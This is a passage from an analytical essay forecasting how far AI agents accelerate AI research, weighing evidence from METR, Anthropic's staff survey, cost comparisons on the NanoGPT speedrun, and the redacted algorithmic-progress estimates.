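The laboratory's pace of research is its pace of software progress. If software supplies half of overall progress, the last two rows become 1.29x and 1.75x. The first falls in the middle hypothesis from the Bayesian example and the second in the top one, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the laboratory buys more chips for experiments as its researchers get faster.

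The university group can't usually make that choice. If its GPUs are always busy, it would gain more from using agents to check code before long jobs or stop hopeless jobs early than from using them to produce more experiments. It may also benefit from picking questions that need little computing. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to work on prompts and the software around a model, which is limited mainly by labour. But some methods only work at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

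METR's result should barely change the forecast for the university group. Anthropic could double its pace whether or not a group with eight GPUs got any faster, so the result is about equally likely whichever hypothesis about the group is true. The group's members would learn more by comparing how many projects they finished in a year, and how long their jobs waited in the queue, before and after they adopted agents.

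### What should change the forecast

An observation should change a forecast only if it is more likely under some hypotheses than under others. An increase in AI-written code would therefore barely change the forecast, because we would expect it whether research had become 5% faster or twice as fast.

Whether the fast pace lasts is much more informative. Suppose a tool had given a one-time boost that tripled the pace of software progress, enough to double overall progress, and ideas got harder to find at the rate assumed earlier. After a year, software would be improving only 1.29 times as fast as without the tool, and overall progress would be only 1.14 times as fast. If Anthropic's models are still improving at twice the old rate in late 2027, a one-time gain is a poor explanation. A return to nearly the old rate would fit the framework precedent well.

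Both the earlier rate of progress and the current one can mislead. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's policy guards against this by comparing the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The current rate could also look too slow, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and scores could flatten while the models kept improving. Companies might also slow down on purpose. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies did so, the slower trend could not be used to judge how much agents help.

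Several other findings should raise the forecast:

- *Agents contribute to the hardest work.* METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One clear case would favour the automation of occupations as a reference class.
- *Agents beat people on cost.* *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people achieve gains of roughly 1% at an estimated $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed gains of 1% to 1.5%. The test left out newer models, and it measures agents working alone instead of with people.
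- *Researchers really are four times as productive.* The title of Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's staff survey makes the point that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its writer's forecasts. It would take something better than a survey to show this, such as a trial in which staff worked without AI for randomly chosen weeks.

Discoveries made outside AI laboratories are a useful check because companies can't tune them the way they can tune benchmark scores. METR's *Notes* include an August study of whether language models have accelerated discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A rise in all three fields would be hard to explain by one company catching up or changing how it reports scores. But cybersecurity and mathematics differ from AI research because researchers in those fields can often check a result without the expense of a large training run.

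The forecast should fall if the gains keep shrinking between the first draft and the finished work. METR's *Notes* also describe a test from March in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed automated tests. If that share stayed high for newer agents while the number of changes grew, reviewers would spend more and more of their time on changes they reject. The forecast should also fall if OpenAI's success rates stop rising for tasks longer than a day, or rise only because researchers delegate easier work.

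The evidence that Anthropic redacted could move the forecast in either direction if it were published, probably further than any new benchmark would. METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on whether software progress sped up, but could not describe them. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. If the estimates showed that software progress had tripled, even a forecaster who started from the precedent of machine learning frameworks would have to assign far more than a 13% probability to a speedup above 1.5x.
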